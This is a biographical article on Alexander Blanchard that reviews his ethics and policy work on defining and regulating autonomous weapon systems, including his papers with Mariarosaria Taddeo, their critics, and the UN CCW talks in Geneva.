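# Alexander Blanchard: from defence ethics at the Alan Turing Institute to SIPRI

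## Education, appointments and the debate he entered

Alexander Blanchard is a British political theorist who studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) and how states might govern that use. He is a Senior Researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that works on conflict, arms and disarmament. Before that he was the Dstl Digital Ethics Fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, a post named after the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research agency of the UK Ministry of Defence. Much of his work concerns autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. At the Turing he wrote mostly about ethics, and in 2022 he and the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo proposed a definition of AWS. At SIPRI he has focused more on what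 governments and international bodies should do, in a 2025 report on multilateral policy and in work on targeting software and the defence industry.

### Training in political theory

Blanchard's SIPRI staff page lists two degrees from the University of Birmingham: a joint honours BA in philosophy and in politics and international relations, and an MA in social and political theory. It also lists a later PhD in political theory from Queen Mary University of London.

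According to The Conversation's *Alexander Blanchard*, a contributor profile from his student days, Blanchard's doctoral research was on the intellectual history of political violence, particularly the rhetorical uses of the word "violence" in 1960s America and present-day biological theories of why people are violent. The research did not involve AI. He was still a PhD candidate in 2019. By the summer of 2020, Queen Mary University of London's *Black Lives Matter and the politics of violence*, a news item about one of his essays, called him "Dr Blanchard", so he finished between those dates.

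In 2019, after a run of incidents in which people threw milkshakes over prominent right-wing figures in Britain, Blanchard wrote *Is throwing a milkshake an act of political violence?* for The Conversation. He thought it hardly was, because by nearly all accounts political violence involves an intention to harm, and the throwers wanted at most to humiliate. He was at least as interested in why people fight over the label. Someone who calls an act "violence" has in a sense already decided that it is wrong, he argued, so the choice of word is a political move as well as a description.

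The following year, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, he wrote a New Statesman essay about violence that people fail to recognise as violence. Drawing on Martin Luther King, Angela Davis and Stokely Carmichael, he argued that nobody can understand open police brutality apart from "structural violence", the harm that racism, poverty and unemployment do without any physical attack. He acknowledged the common objection that this makes the word too broad to mean much, and replied that physical violence grows out of structural violence and is continuous with it. That reply is not quite enough, because a cause of violence need not itself be violence. He drew a stronger practical point from it, that officials who treat police violence as a separate, technical matter will choose technical remedies such as bias training and leave the structural violence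 unaddressed.

SIPRI also lists a post as Assistant Lecturer in science and technology studies at the University of Copenhagen. The field studies how institutions and politics shape science and technology, and how science and technology shape them in turn. His listed areas of expertise still include "sociology of science". SIPRI gives no dates for the job, but if it came between the doctorate and the Turing, it was probably short, because he was publishing with Taddeo by 2021.

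### The Turing fellowship and who paid for it

The Alan Turing Institute is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In May 2020 it announced that Mariarosaria Taddeo, of the University of Oxford, would be its Dstl Ethics Fellow and lead a two-year project on the ethics of data science and AI in national security and defence. According to the press release, Oxford Internet Institute's *The Turing appoints Dstl Ethics Fellow Mariarosaria Taddeo* (2020), the project would examine how to trust these technologies, how to assign moral responsibility for what an autonomous artificial agent does, and under what conditions a military can justify using them. Her university profile, Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo*, dates the fellowship from 2021 to 2025, so it seems to have started later than the announcement suggests and run well past the original two years.

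Blanchard's title was nearly the same as Taddeo's, but she was the principal investigator, responsible for directing the grant. His dates are less certain. He gave the Turing as his affiliation in August 2022, when he and Taddeo published their paper on definitions, and again in a paper published in April 2023. He was at SIPRI by April 2024. Journals often publish articles months after their authors finish them, so he may have moved before the April 2023 paper came out.

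The money came from the defence budget. Taddeo (2022), in *Why we need philosophy and ethics of cyber warfare*, named the source as the science and technology portfolio of the UK's Defence Chief Scientific Advisor, which paid through Dstl's Autonomy Programme. In other words, a defence ministry was paying for research into how defence ministries may use AI, and a reader is entitled to ask what difference that made. The press release speaks of helping to ensure a "smooth transition" of the technology from research into defence applications, which rather assumes that the transition ought to happen. Taddeo has also sat since 2021 on the panel that advises the ministry on AI ethics, and the panel had a hand in the ethical principles that the ministry published in June 2022. (She said so herself when she welcomed them.)

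However, *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) criticised the ministry's own definition of an autonomous system for setting the bar so high that Britain could keep adding autonomy to its weapons without ever reaching it. This suggests that the work was not written to reassure its funder. If the funding did influence the work, it more likely did so through the choice of questions, which leaned towards the conditions for using AI in defence and towards guidance that an official could apply.

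The programme covered more than weapons. In 2021 Taddeo and Blanchard, with McNeish and Edgar, published a set of ethical principles for AI in national defence. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, Blanchard and Taddeo (2023) reviewed the literature on AI in intelligence work and made recommendations to intelligence agencies. Blanchard also returned to policing in a solo article, *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict* (2023). The San Francisco police had proposed using bomb disposal robots to kill, and the press had wrongly described the robots as autonomous weapons. The mistake led Blanchard to ask what would follow if a police force did want AWS. He argued that the debate was poorly prepared for this question because it was stuck in a "killing paradigm".

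### The move to SIPRI

SIPRI dates from 1966. It works from open sources and writes for policymakers, journalists and other researchers. According to the EU Non-proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute*, it cooperates closely with the United Nations, the European Union and the international bodies that oversee nuclear energy and the ban on chemical weapons. Blanchard's move to SIPRI therefore changed his audience. At the Turing, he had worked for one government's defence establishment, with academic journals as a main outlet. SIPRI addresses many governments, including some that disagree about whether to restrict these weapons at all.

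Blanchard belongs to SIPRI's Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme. SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence* describes research on the uses of AI in conventional, cyber and nuclear forces, the humanitarian and strategic risks that follow, and ways to govern those risks through international law, arms control and responsible research. Within this research, he currently works on the control of autonomy in weapon systems and on what SIPRI calls "organizational practices" for governing AI, roughly an institution's internal measures for managing its use of the technology. His stated interests also include the defence industry, just war theory (the tradition of moral argument about when and how it is right to fight) and the ethics of political violence, so he has kept an interest in the subject of his doctorate.

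Earlier in his time at the institute, he worked on a joint project with the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, funded by the Council of the European Union. *Alexander Blanchard*, an author page on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says the project concerned the security risks of dual-use civilian technologies, which are developed for ordinary purposes but can be turned to military or harmful ones. The project has a different starting point from the weapons work, because a treaty on weapons binds states, whereas much civilian AI comes from companies and university laboratories whose staff may never have thought arms control had anything to do with them. Vincent Boulanin, who directs the SIPRI programme, works on the same problem. HCSS's *GC REAIM Expert*, a profile of him, calls responsible innovation a form of "upstream" governance because it is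 meant to influence a technology while people are still designing it.

Blanchard has written with others for most of his career, and his main collaborators changed with the job.

| Period | Collaborator | Position | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute (joint papers from 2021) | Mariarosaria Taddeo | Dstl Ethics Fellow and principal investigator | Digital ethics, philosophy of technology |
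| SIPRI (by April 2024) | Laura Bruun | Researcher | AWS, military AI and the law of armed conflict |
| SIPRI | Netta Goussac | Senior Researcher | Governance of AI |
| SIPRI | Vincent Boulanin | Programme Director | Autonomy in weapons, military and civilian AI |

### Autonomous weapons and the talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is usually defined as a weapon that, once a person has switched it on, finds and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense adopted this definition in 2012 and included weapons that an operator can watch and override. A drone whose pilot picks the target over a video link is not an AWS, no matter how much software helps to fly it. Nor is a decision support system, which proposes targets but leaves the attack to people, although the difference is small if those people approve every target it proposes.

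Some weapons of this kind are already in service. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* classes missile interceptors such as Israel's Iron Dome as defensive autonomous systems, and explains that armies want them because the threat moves so fast that the response has to be automatic. Speed is also a large part of AI's appeal in other military uses. Armed forces hope, too, that AI will run their supply chains better and process more intelligence data than human analysts can handle. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* describes heavy investment around the world based on such hopes, but notes that fighting remained largely a human activity. Weapons that learn might also cope with situations that no programmer foresaw, though Taddeo and Blanchard point out that this capacity to adapt also makes them hard to predict.

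Most of the legal argument is about international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and to use only the force needed for a legitimate military purpose. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts these rules, but they disagree about whether a machine can follow them. Telling a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or from a soldier who is trying to surrender, requires understanding the context, and in 2022 Taddeo and Blanchard judged that existing systems could not do this precisely enough. They also thought that better technology might one day remove this objection, at least in theory.

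Weapons that keep learning after they are deployed raise a separate legal difficulty. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review a new weapon before they use it, but if the software keeps changing in the field, the weapon may come to differ from the version that passed review.

Proponents of the argument from human dignity hold that a machine's decision to kill wrongs the person killed, even when the target is lawful and the aim is perfect, because the wrong lies in how the decision was made. Better technology would therefore not remove the wrong. They appeal to the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people where no treaty does. Israel replied in Geneva in 2018 that weapons do not decide anything and that humans always decide to use them.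 This is right about the launch but less convincing about what follows, since the officer who launches an AWS may know what sort of target it will look for but not whom it will find.

Responsibility is hard to place for a similar reason. If an AWS kills civilians whom nobody meant to kill, the commander can say that the machine behaved unexpectedly, and the programmer can say that the commander chose where to send it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Other critics worry that a government that can fight without persuading its soldiers or voters may fight more often, and that a weaker enemy without such weapons may turn to terrorism. These forecasts about political behaviour are harder to test than a claim about what a sensor can recognise.

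Scholars had been arguing about autonomous weapon systems (AWS) since the early 2000s, when the roboticist Ronald Arkin defended them while Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow called for a ban. Governments became much more involved after 2012, the year of the US policy and of *Losing Humanity*, a Human Rights Watch report that made the case against "killer robots". In 2014 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an arms-control treaty that restricts certain weapons, began to discuss the subject in Geneva, and in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the discussions. The GGE uses the term lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which Taddeo and Blanchard take to mean only AWS intended to use force against people. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can hold up an agreement.

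*Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that the UN had so far discussed military AI primarily in the GGE. The UN had no comparable forum for uses of AI that do not themselves apply force.

Delegations made slow progress on defining the subject of the talks. In 2014 many thought it too early for a definition, though many also thought that "meaningful human control", meaning the control people ought to keep over a weapon's use of force, could be a helpful idea. In 2017 some encouraged a working definition, while others still thought it premature even to start on one. By 2018 the group had concluded that autonomy comes in degrees and that a purely technical threshold would be difficult to set. In 2019 it agreed that autonomous functions in identifying, selecting or engaging a target were essential to the subject, and it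 listed characteristics such weapons might have, including predictability and the ability to adapt, but it still had no definition. By August 2020 thirty states had reportedly endorsed a pre-emptive ban. In official documents from the same period, Taddeo and Blanchard found twelve different accounts of what such a ban would cover.

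## The Turing papers with Taddeo: defining autonomous weapons and answering for them

In August 2022, Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve definitions of autonomous weapons from ten states, NATO and the ICRC. They thought the differences between the definitions did practical harm, because a state can support a ban on autonomous weapons and mean only weapons that nobody has built. So they looked for what each definition left out, and then wrote their own.

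### Definitions that exempt real weapons

Under Britain's definition, an autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Taddeo and Blanchard judged that no AI system could do this and that none was likely to. (They wrote before AI agents could work for hours from a loosely worded request, so such a system looks less remote now.) Because the definition was so demanding, Britain's statement that it had no plans to acquire autonomous weapons put no limit on what it could build, as the campaign group Article 36 had complained in 2018. Britain also adopted NATO's definition without withdrawing its own, which left it with two different tests.

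France defined autonomous weapons as having a total absence of human supervision, with no link to the chain of command, and added that such weapons did not yet exist. China listed five features in 2018, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it kills regardless of circumstances. A weapon that can be switched off would seem to fall outside that list, so China gave up very little when it backed a ban. In 2011, its army had used a much wider description, covering any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

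Taddeo and Blanchard acknowledged that a definition aimed at future weapons may let regulation get ahead of the technology, but they thought the drawbacks outweighed this advantage. Such a definition draws attention away from weapons that armies already have or will have soon, and it makes a promise not to build autonomous weapons nearly worthless.

They found the opposite fault in NATO's definition, which describes a system that pursues "desired goals" without specifying whether these are a government's political aims or the machine's immediate task. They preferred the approach of the ICRC and the US Department of Defense, which define autonomous weapons by what they do. The ICRC uses the common definition of a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, and specifies that selecting includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. The ICRC intended this definition to cover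 some weapons already in service, so that people can ask what makes those weapons acceptable and whether the same is true of new ones.

### Autonomy, control, learning and purpose

Taddeo and Blanchard drew four elements from the twelve definitions: autonomy, the capacity to adapt, human control, and the purpose for which someone uses the weapon. Their most useful step was to separate autonomy from control. An autonomous weapon doesn't need human intervention, but a person may still be able to control it. The weapons that the US policy describes as "human-supervised", for example, are autonomous even though an officer can override them. The French definition instead treats autonomy and control as opposites, so it counts a weapon as autonomous only once nobody can control it.

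If autonomy and control are separate, the main question for governments becomes how much control people should keep, and they can answer that without waiting to see how capable the machines become. This also weakens an excuse for delay, Russia's 2017 argument that people understood LAWS too poorly to justify restricting them in advance.

However, Taddeo and Blanchard took a broad view of control, holding that people can exert it at several levels, including the political decision to deploy a weapon at all. By that standard, almost every weapon is under some human control. They left it to later work to determine which forms of control are desirable, though they noted that a 2020 study by SIPRI and the ICRC had found that control could be applied in three areas: the limits set on the weapon, the environment it operates in, and the way people and machine work together.

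Only the French and Chinese definitions covered adaptation by mentioning learning. Taddeo and Blanchard criticised even the two definitions they liked best, the American and the ICRC's, for omitting it, because the unpredictability that comes with learning makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a weapon's actions. They also complained that most definitions left the reader to infer the system's purpose from the word "weapon", and that none specified which steps of an attack the machine performs. They repeated the political theorist Heather Roff's question about whether "select" in the US definition includes detecting the target, since much of the ethical problem disappears if a person does the detecting.

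### Their definition, and four weapons to test it on

Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition describes an autonomous weapons system (AWS) as an "artificial agent" that can, at the very minimum, change its own internal states to pursue a goal in a changing environment without another agent directly intervening. It may also be able to change its own "transition rules". People deploy it to exert kinetic force on a physical object or a person, and it can identify, select or attack that target without another agent's intervention. They may or may not keep some form of control over it afterwards. A lethal AWS is one whose goal is to use force against human beings.

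In computer science, a system's internal state is its configuration at a given moment, and a transition rule determines how it moves from one state to the next. For example, a computer tracking an incoming rocket changes its state each time it revises its estimate of the rocket's position, but the rule for revising the estimate stays the same. A system that learns can also change the rule. Taddeo and Blanchard counted a system as autonomous if it could change state without another agent's direct intervention, and they wrote that both rule-based and learning systems meet this criterion.

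The definition is easier to judge when applied to actual weapons. The table assumes that the interceptor fires without waiting for approval and that both drones can choose and attack targets by themselves.

| Weapon | Taddeo and Blanchard | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Not an AWS | AWS, read literally |
| Rule-based missile interceptor | AWS, but not a lethal one | AWS |
| Drone that learns in the field | AWS | AWS |
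| Armed drone sent only to observe | Not an AWS on that mission | AWS |

Taddeo and Blanchard explicitly excluded landmines, which they called automatic because a mine pursues no goal and only reacts to a trigger. The ICRC's wording does not make this distinction. A mine detects and attacks whoever steps on it with no human involved, and the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, count landmines among the weapons that definitions of this kind cover. One could reply that a mine does not "select" anybody, but that depends on what selecting means, which the ICRC's definition does not explain.

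The interceptor passes both tests, but it is more like a landmine than it looks. As an example of a weapon that works without adapting, Taddeo and Blanchard imagined a sensor that detects an incoming object and a program that fires at it. That description amounts to a landmine with a radar. A real interceptor is easier to distinguish from a landmine because it predicts the object's path and corrects its aim as new readings arrive.

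Both definitions include the drone that learns, but only Taddeo and Blanchard's separates it from the interceptor, and the difference matters to anyone who has to test such a system before using it. The observing drone is a problem for their definition, which excludes it because nobody deployed it to use force, even though it has the same weapons and software as it would on a strike mission.

The "or" in "identify, select or attack" also has an effect that Taddeo and Blanchard do not discuss. The ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous only if it selects *and* attacks targets. Read strictly, their wording would include the many weapons that work like a drone that identifies targets by itself and then waits for a pilot to fire.

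### Lundgren and Wood's objections

In November 2026 Lundgren and Wood placed Taddeo and Blanchard's definition in a group they call "demanding", together with the old British one, even though the two had criticised the British definition for demanding too much. Lundgren and Wood chose Taddeo and Blanchard's definition as their main target because they consider it one of the best developed of its kind, and they say they judge it mainly by how well it fits ordinary usage. Some of their objections are much stronger than others.

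Lundgren and Wood make two objections to the term "artificial agent". They argue that a human clone would be an artificial agent, yet nobody should call a cloned soldier a weapon system. They also argue that if agency implies the ability to take responsibility for one's choices, no existing machine is an agent and the definition covers nothing. Neither objection is strong. Taddeo and Blanchard took the term from computer science, where it doesn't imply moral responsibility. Lundgren and Wood accept that "autonomy" means something much more demanding to philosophers than to engineers, and they could have allowed for the same difference with "agent". Still, the word may mislead diplomats who have never read any agent theory, and diplomats were among the intended readers.

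The objection about force is better. Limiting the definition to "kinetic force" against a "physical entity" leaves out cyberattacks and electronic warfare, such as jamming the signals a drone uses to navigate. An autonomous jammer can disable a drone as surely as a missile can, and many jammers cover an area without aiming at any particular object. But a definition that covers every form of attack may cover too much. Lundgren and Wood themselves criticise the ICRC's sort of definition partly because it might include a chatbot that picks out foreign citizens and sends them propaganda. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition excludes such a chatbot because it is restricted to kinetic force.

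Lundgren and Wood are right about purpose, as the observing drone shows. Its operators might switch it from watching to striking halfway through a flight, and under Taddeo and Blanchard's definition it would only then become an autonomous weapon system (AWS). The definition would also make a self-driving car an AWS for as long as an insurgent was using it to ram a gate. Lundgren and Wood say it is more natural to call this a car that someone is using as a weapon. The distinction matters in law because rules for weapons should not apply to ordinary cars or lapse whenever an armed drone is on reconnaissance. Taddeo and Blanchard could fix the definition by referring to what a weapon's makers designed it to do.

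Lundgren and Wood consider their last objection the most serious. Taddeo and Blanchard had promised a "value-neutral" definition that supporters and opponents of these weapons could both rely on, but Lundgren and Wood reply that it settles the argument in advance. They argue that a weapon that rewrites itself in the field could not pass the legal review that new weapons need, and would break the rule against weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. If AWS are by definition such weapons, they argue, the only reasonable conclusion is to ban them all.

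The definition does not support this, because it makes learning optional ("may also be endowed"), and the paper adds that rule-based systems qualify as autonomous. Any tracking computer changes its internal state, and nobody thinks that makes a weapon impossible to review. The definition also includes some weapons that may be unlawful, but that is no objection to it, since any sensible definition of "bomb" includes unlawful bombs.

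Taddeo and Blanchard's wording encouraged the misreading, though. They list the weights of a neural network as part of an internal state, and weights usually change through learning. They headed the relevant part of the paper "Autonomous, Self-Learning, Weapons Systems". Near the end of the paper, they describe their definition as referring to an agent "endowed with some abilities for changing its transition rules", omitting the definition's "may". Lundgren and Wood add that two companion papers, on predictability and on the duty to use minimal force, make criticisms of AWS that hold only if the weapons learn in the field. If that is correct, the definition is neutral enough, but Taddeo and Blanchard did not always keep to it.

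Lundgren and Wood prefer a short base definition that people can add to for a given purpose. Theirs covers machine-based weapon systems that, if they work properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. A regulator might add the level of autonomy, which functions are autonomous, or whether the targets are people or objects. They include the phrase "if properly functioning" because they find that nearly every other definition, including Taddeo and Blanchard's, depends on what a weapon can do and so excludes a weapon whenever it breaks down.

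### What the Geneva group agreed in 2026

On 4 September 2026 the GGE, which had failed to agree a definition of LAWS in its earlier years, adopted a report that describes them in paragraph 25. Aurel Sari quotes the description in the EJIL:Talk! analysis *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). According to that description, a LAWS consists of one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator intervening.

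The wording changed considerably along the way. The draft in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) used the phrase "functionally integrated combination" and did not mention death in its main sentence. It only added that the possibility of using a weapon without killing did not exclude it from the description. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists further suggestions from the chair on this paragraph, dated 31 August, the first day of the final week.

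According to a United Nations machine transcript of the session, the chair recorded before the adoption that the group understood the paragraph to depend on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. The group had considered proposals based on design purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. On weapons that receive a list of targets in advance, the chair said that if the people planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation themselves, that is a specific group of targets, but a weapon that is given a category and finds the members itself still counts as a LAWS.

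So the GGE deliberately departed from Taddeo and Blanchard's definition. Under paragraph 25, the armed drone sent only to observe is a LAWS if it could kill on its own. Taddeo and Blanchard's narrower idea of a lethal weapon excludes the missile interceptor, which the GGE's wording may well include. Lundgren and Wood think that wording is far too broad because a great many weapons for use against objects are "capable of" killing, as when debris from a destroyed missile falls on a town. Their reading is hard to reject because the chair said that "is capable of" governs everything after it, including the manner of engagement.

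The sentence also omits learning, which Taddeo and Blanchard most wanted definitions to include. It is closer to their view on control. The chair listed the description of LAWS and the requirement of human judgement and control as separate items when he presented the report to states, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. A weapon can therefore be a LAWS and still be under control, as Taddeo and Blanchard had argued in 2022. There is no evidence that delegates took the idea from them.

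Sari is worried about the phrase "operating together". The earlier phrase about functional integration covered only parts that the weapon needs to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the earlier phrase did not count the station as part of the weapon. The chair said that the new phrase means the same. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and the combination changes from hour to hour. It could then be impossible to say in advance what the weapon consists of, and states might have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon. Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that it regarded paragraph 25 as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings.

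### Who answers for the weapon

Blanchard and Taddeo wanted a clear definition largely to help work out who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do. They had already raised that question in 2021, in the paper on ethical principles for AI in national defence that they wrote with McNeish and Edgar. The paper divides military uses of AI into three categories. "Sustainment and support" is mostly logistics and back-office work, "adversarial and non-kinetic" use includes cyber operations, and "adversarial and kinetic" use ranges from software that helps to identify targets to autonomous weapons.

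The paper proposes five principles. Uses of AI should be justified and people should be able to override them; systems and processes should be just and transparent; humans should keep moral responsibility; they should keep meaningful control; and the AI systems should be reliable. Few defence ministries would object to these principles in the abstract. The categories matter more, because the same principle sets a much stricter standard for a missile than for a program that orders spare parts. Taddeo and Blanchard wrote a year later that the responsibility gap is a problem in all three categories and especially worrying in the kinetic one, given the stakes.

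In *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Taddeo and Blanchard looked for a way to close the responsibility gap. They argued that a person bears "meaningful" moral responsibility for an AWS only if others have a fair reason to hold that person responsible and the person accepts the judgement as one about their own moral character. Because an AWS is unpredictable, it can produce outcomes that an officer neither intended nor could foresee. Nobody can fairly blame the officer for such an outcome unless the officer agreed beforehand to answer for it.

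Taddeo and Blanchard called such an agreement a "moral gambit". The officer deploys the weapon expecting it to work as intended, knows that it may not, and accepts responsibility either way. They thought the gambit permissible for non-lethal AWS but not for lethal ones. The distinction is plausible, because an officer can repair or pay for a wrecked radar station but has no right to gamble with a family's lives.

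In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects to a related argument about criminal liability. He argues that human soldiers also kill civilians by honest mistake, and usually nobody goes to prison for that either, so the gap is not unique to machines. This is a good reply to the claim that AWS would create impunity where none existed. It is less effective against the moral argument, because a soldier's mistake was at least made by a person, who can be sorry for it.

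The gambit also depends on how unpredictable the weapon is. In their paper on definitions, Taddeo and Blanchard traced both the unpredictability and the responsibility gap to the weapon's capacity to adapt. A rule-based interceptor, which they also count as an AWS, adapts much less. Its commander takes a risk closer to the one commanders already take with artillery, so the case for calling it a gamble is weaker.

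### Whether autonomous weapons make war too easy

Blanchard, as lead author, and Taddeo published *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Jus ad Bellum* in March 2022. *Jus ad bellum* is the part of just war theory that concerns the decision to go to war. Critics who expected AWS to make wars more frequent had appealed to two of its principles, proportionality and last resort. Proportionality requires the good that a war achieves to outweigh its harm. Last resort requires leaders to try the alternatives first, and critics feared that the promise of a clean, precise war would make it easier to persuade the public to support one.

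Blanchard and Taddeo took both fears seriously but thought that the principles could not support them. Nobody can reliably calculate the proportionality of a whole war, and a weapon's precision is separate from the proportionality of the war in which an army uses it. Last resort imposes a duty on leaders, and that duty stays the same however tempting the weapon. They added that this did not make AWS acceptable, and that people first needed to understand how such weapons change war itself.

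The argument about last resort is correct, but it gives their case little support. If a weapon makes leaders more likely to break a duty, that is a reason to restrict the weapon, even though the duty has not changed. Taddeo and Blanchard seem to have given this some weight. In the August paper on definitions, they listed the danger that AWS would lower the barriers to war among the main ethical questions about these weapons, and did not repeat their doubts about it.

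## At SIPRI: how states might regulate autonomous weapons

In April 2024 Blanchard published a post on the ICRC's blog about why the UN talks had made so little progress on ethics. Moral objections had helped to start the talks. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that even if autonomous weapons could meet every legal requirement, it might be wrong in principle to let them decide who lives and who dies. Within six months governments had approved a first meeting, and delegates had brought up ethics ever since. But when the GGE adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, it affirmed the relevance of ethics in the preamble and not in the principles.

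### Why ethics stalled in Geneva

Blanchard thought one cause was a lack of precedent in arms control. Moral concern has often prompted new limits on weapons, but diplomats in formal talks usually turn it into a question of IHL, such as whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, or of security, such as whether it will spread. With AWS, the moral concern stayed separate from these questions, and delegates had little experience handling it.

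The forum made this worse, because the CCW belongs to IHL and the GGE's mandate directs it to draw on legal, military and technological expertise but not on ethics. People who wanted to raise moral questions therefore attached them to concepts that lawyers already used. Blanchard's example is "meaningful human control", which became a stand-in for ethics in the GGE, so the ethical debate suffered when the phrase lost favour. He suggested that people might need a new concept for raising ethical questions, and that finding one would get harder as delegates moved on to detailed safeguards. The idea of control survives in the GGE's 2026 report, which includes a requirement of human judgement and control, but a delegate can accept that requirement without having a view on why control matters morally.

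His remaining explanation was that delegates misunderstood ethics. For Blanchard, ethics is an open enquiry into what people ought to do and why, which can help lawyers see where a legal concept needs more detail. Delegates have little time, so they tend to treat it as a set of fixed positions, which makes it look like a second rulebook competing with the law. This description is fair, but some participants do hold a fixed position. Someone who believes a machine should never decide to kill a person wants a rule against it, whatever IHL currently allows, and will not be satisfied with help in interpreting IHL.

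The post is most useful on risk management. Blanchard argued that people always interpret law against a background of beliefs, which often include an unstated moral stance. The GGE had increasingly treated regulation as risk management, an approach that assumes armies will use the technology and that engineers can and should improve it. An official who asks how to reduce a weapon's error rate has already skipped the question of whether anyone should use it. The same could be said of the principles for defence AI that Blanchard helped write in 2021, which set conditions for use. In the post, he did not argue that risk management was the wrong approach, only that states should be open about choosing it. Nor did he repeat his and Taddeo's 2022 conclusion that nobody may take the moral gamble of deploying a lethal AWS.

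### Asking states what they want

In February 2025 Blanchard and colleagues published a SIPRI backgrounder, *Dilemmas in the policy debate on autonomous weapon systems*. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) followed in September and sets out the choices open to governments. It draws on official documents and statements, and on confidential interviews with state representatives from all the UN's regional groups and with people from non-governmental organisations. Confidentiality probably made officials franker, but readers cannot check who held which view. The report also does not give the number of interviews, and it describes opinions as those of "some" or "many".

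The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the study. The Netherlands also chaired the GGE and led the drafting of its "rolling text", which collected the points on which delegates had provisionally agreed. One of the study's recommendations is to build on that text. Many governments with no stake in the study also favoured this, so there was a good case for the advice regardless of who paid for it.

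Blanchard and Goussac distinguish between a process, an output and an outcome. A process is the way states deliberate, including the forum, its rules and the issues it may discuss. An output is what they produce, such as a treaty, a code of conduct or a political statement. An outcome is what changes in the world, such as armies no longer using a certain type of AWS. People who campaign for or against a treaty easily overlook this distinction. A treaty may change very little if none of the states that build these weapons joins it.

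The interviewees disagreed about this. Some wanted a binding treaty because they expected it to affect states' behaviour most. Others thought any agreement would achieve little without the states most likely to acquire AWS, and they named China, India, Russia and the United States among these. Some objected that these countries have a poor record of supporting IHL and should not have an outsized influence on it.

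They also disagreed about timing. Some feared that states would make rules too early and miss the most common uses of the weapons. Others pointed to the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which followed Israel's use of them in Lebanon in 2006, and concluded that progress on AWS might also have to wait for a disaster. Waiting may be a bad plan, both because people would die and because an AWS disaster could be hard to recognise. Unexploded cluster bombs are visible in the fields, but wreckage does not readily show whether a person or a program chose the target. Many interviewees expected the process to take years more, and some thought a treaty would take another decade. The interviewees agreed only that states should not decide their next step before the GGE's mandate ran out at the end of 2026.

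Officials also disagreed about the value of modest results. Some thought "something is better than nothing", because even a declaration without legal force can influence armies and give later negotiators a place to start. Others feared that reluctant governments would cite any weak agreement as proof that they had done their part. One person told Blanchard and Goussac that a ban on "non-existent" weapons would be unacceptable. Taddeo and Blanchard had made the same complaint in 2022 about definitions that cover only weapons nobody has built.

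Much of what shapes a country's position is never discussed in Geneva. Foreign ministries tend to prioritise humanitarian concerns, while defence ministries tend to prioritise the weapons' military usefulness, so a state's policy depends partly on which ministry is in charge. Worsening security also makes governments unwilling to accept limits that an enemy might not accept. Finland, Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic states all cited security when they announced their withdrawal from the treaty against anti-personnel mines.

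Officials also weighed whether an agreement should cover human rights and security as well as IHL, and whether it should restate existing law or add to it. They wanted the various UN discussions to be coherent, by which they mostly meant that no forum should repeat or contradict another's work. Blanchard and Goussac thought this too narrow, since one forum could draft detailed treaty language while another built wider support. They also noticed that nobody had mentioned the danger that new agreements would leave states with different obligations in war.

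### The available routes

The choice of forum largely determines what states can produce and who can stop them.

| Forum | How it decides | What it could produce | What the people interviewed thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | By consensus | A new protocol, legal guidance or a declaration | Expert, and includes the military powers, but prone to deadlock |
| UN General Assembly | By majority if necessary | A treaty, resolutions or a standing body | Nearly universal, but a vote can give a false impression of agreement |
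| Elsewhere in the UN, such as the Human Rights Council | Depends on the forum | Resolutions or a standing body | Useful for questions the CCW cannot treat fully |
| Outside the UN | As the participants choose | Any of these except a UN resolution | Less legitimate, and likely to lack important states |

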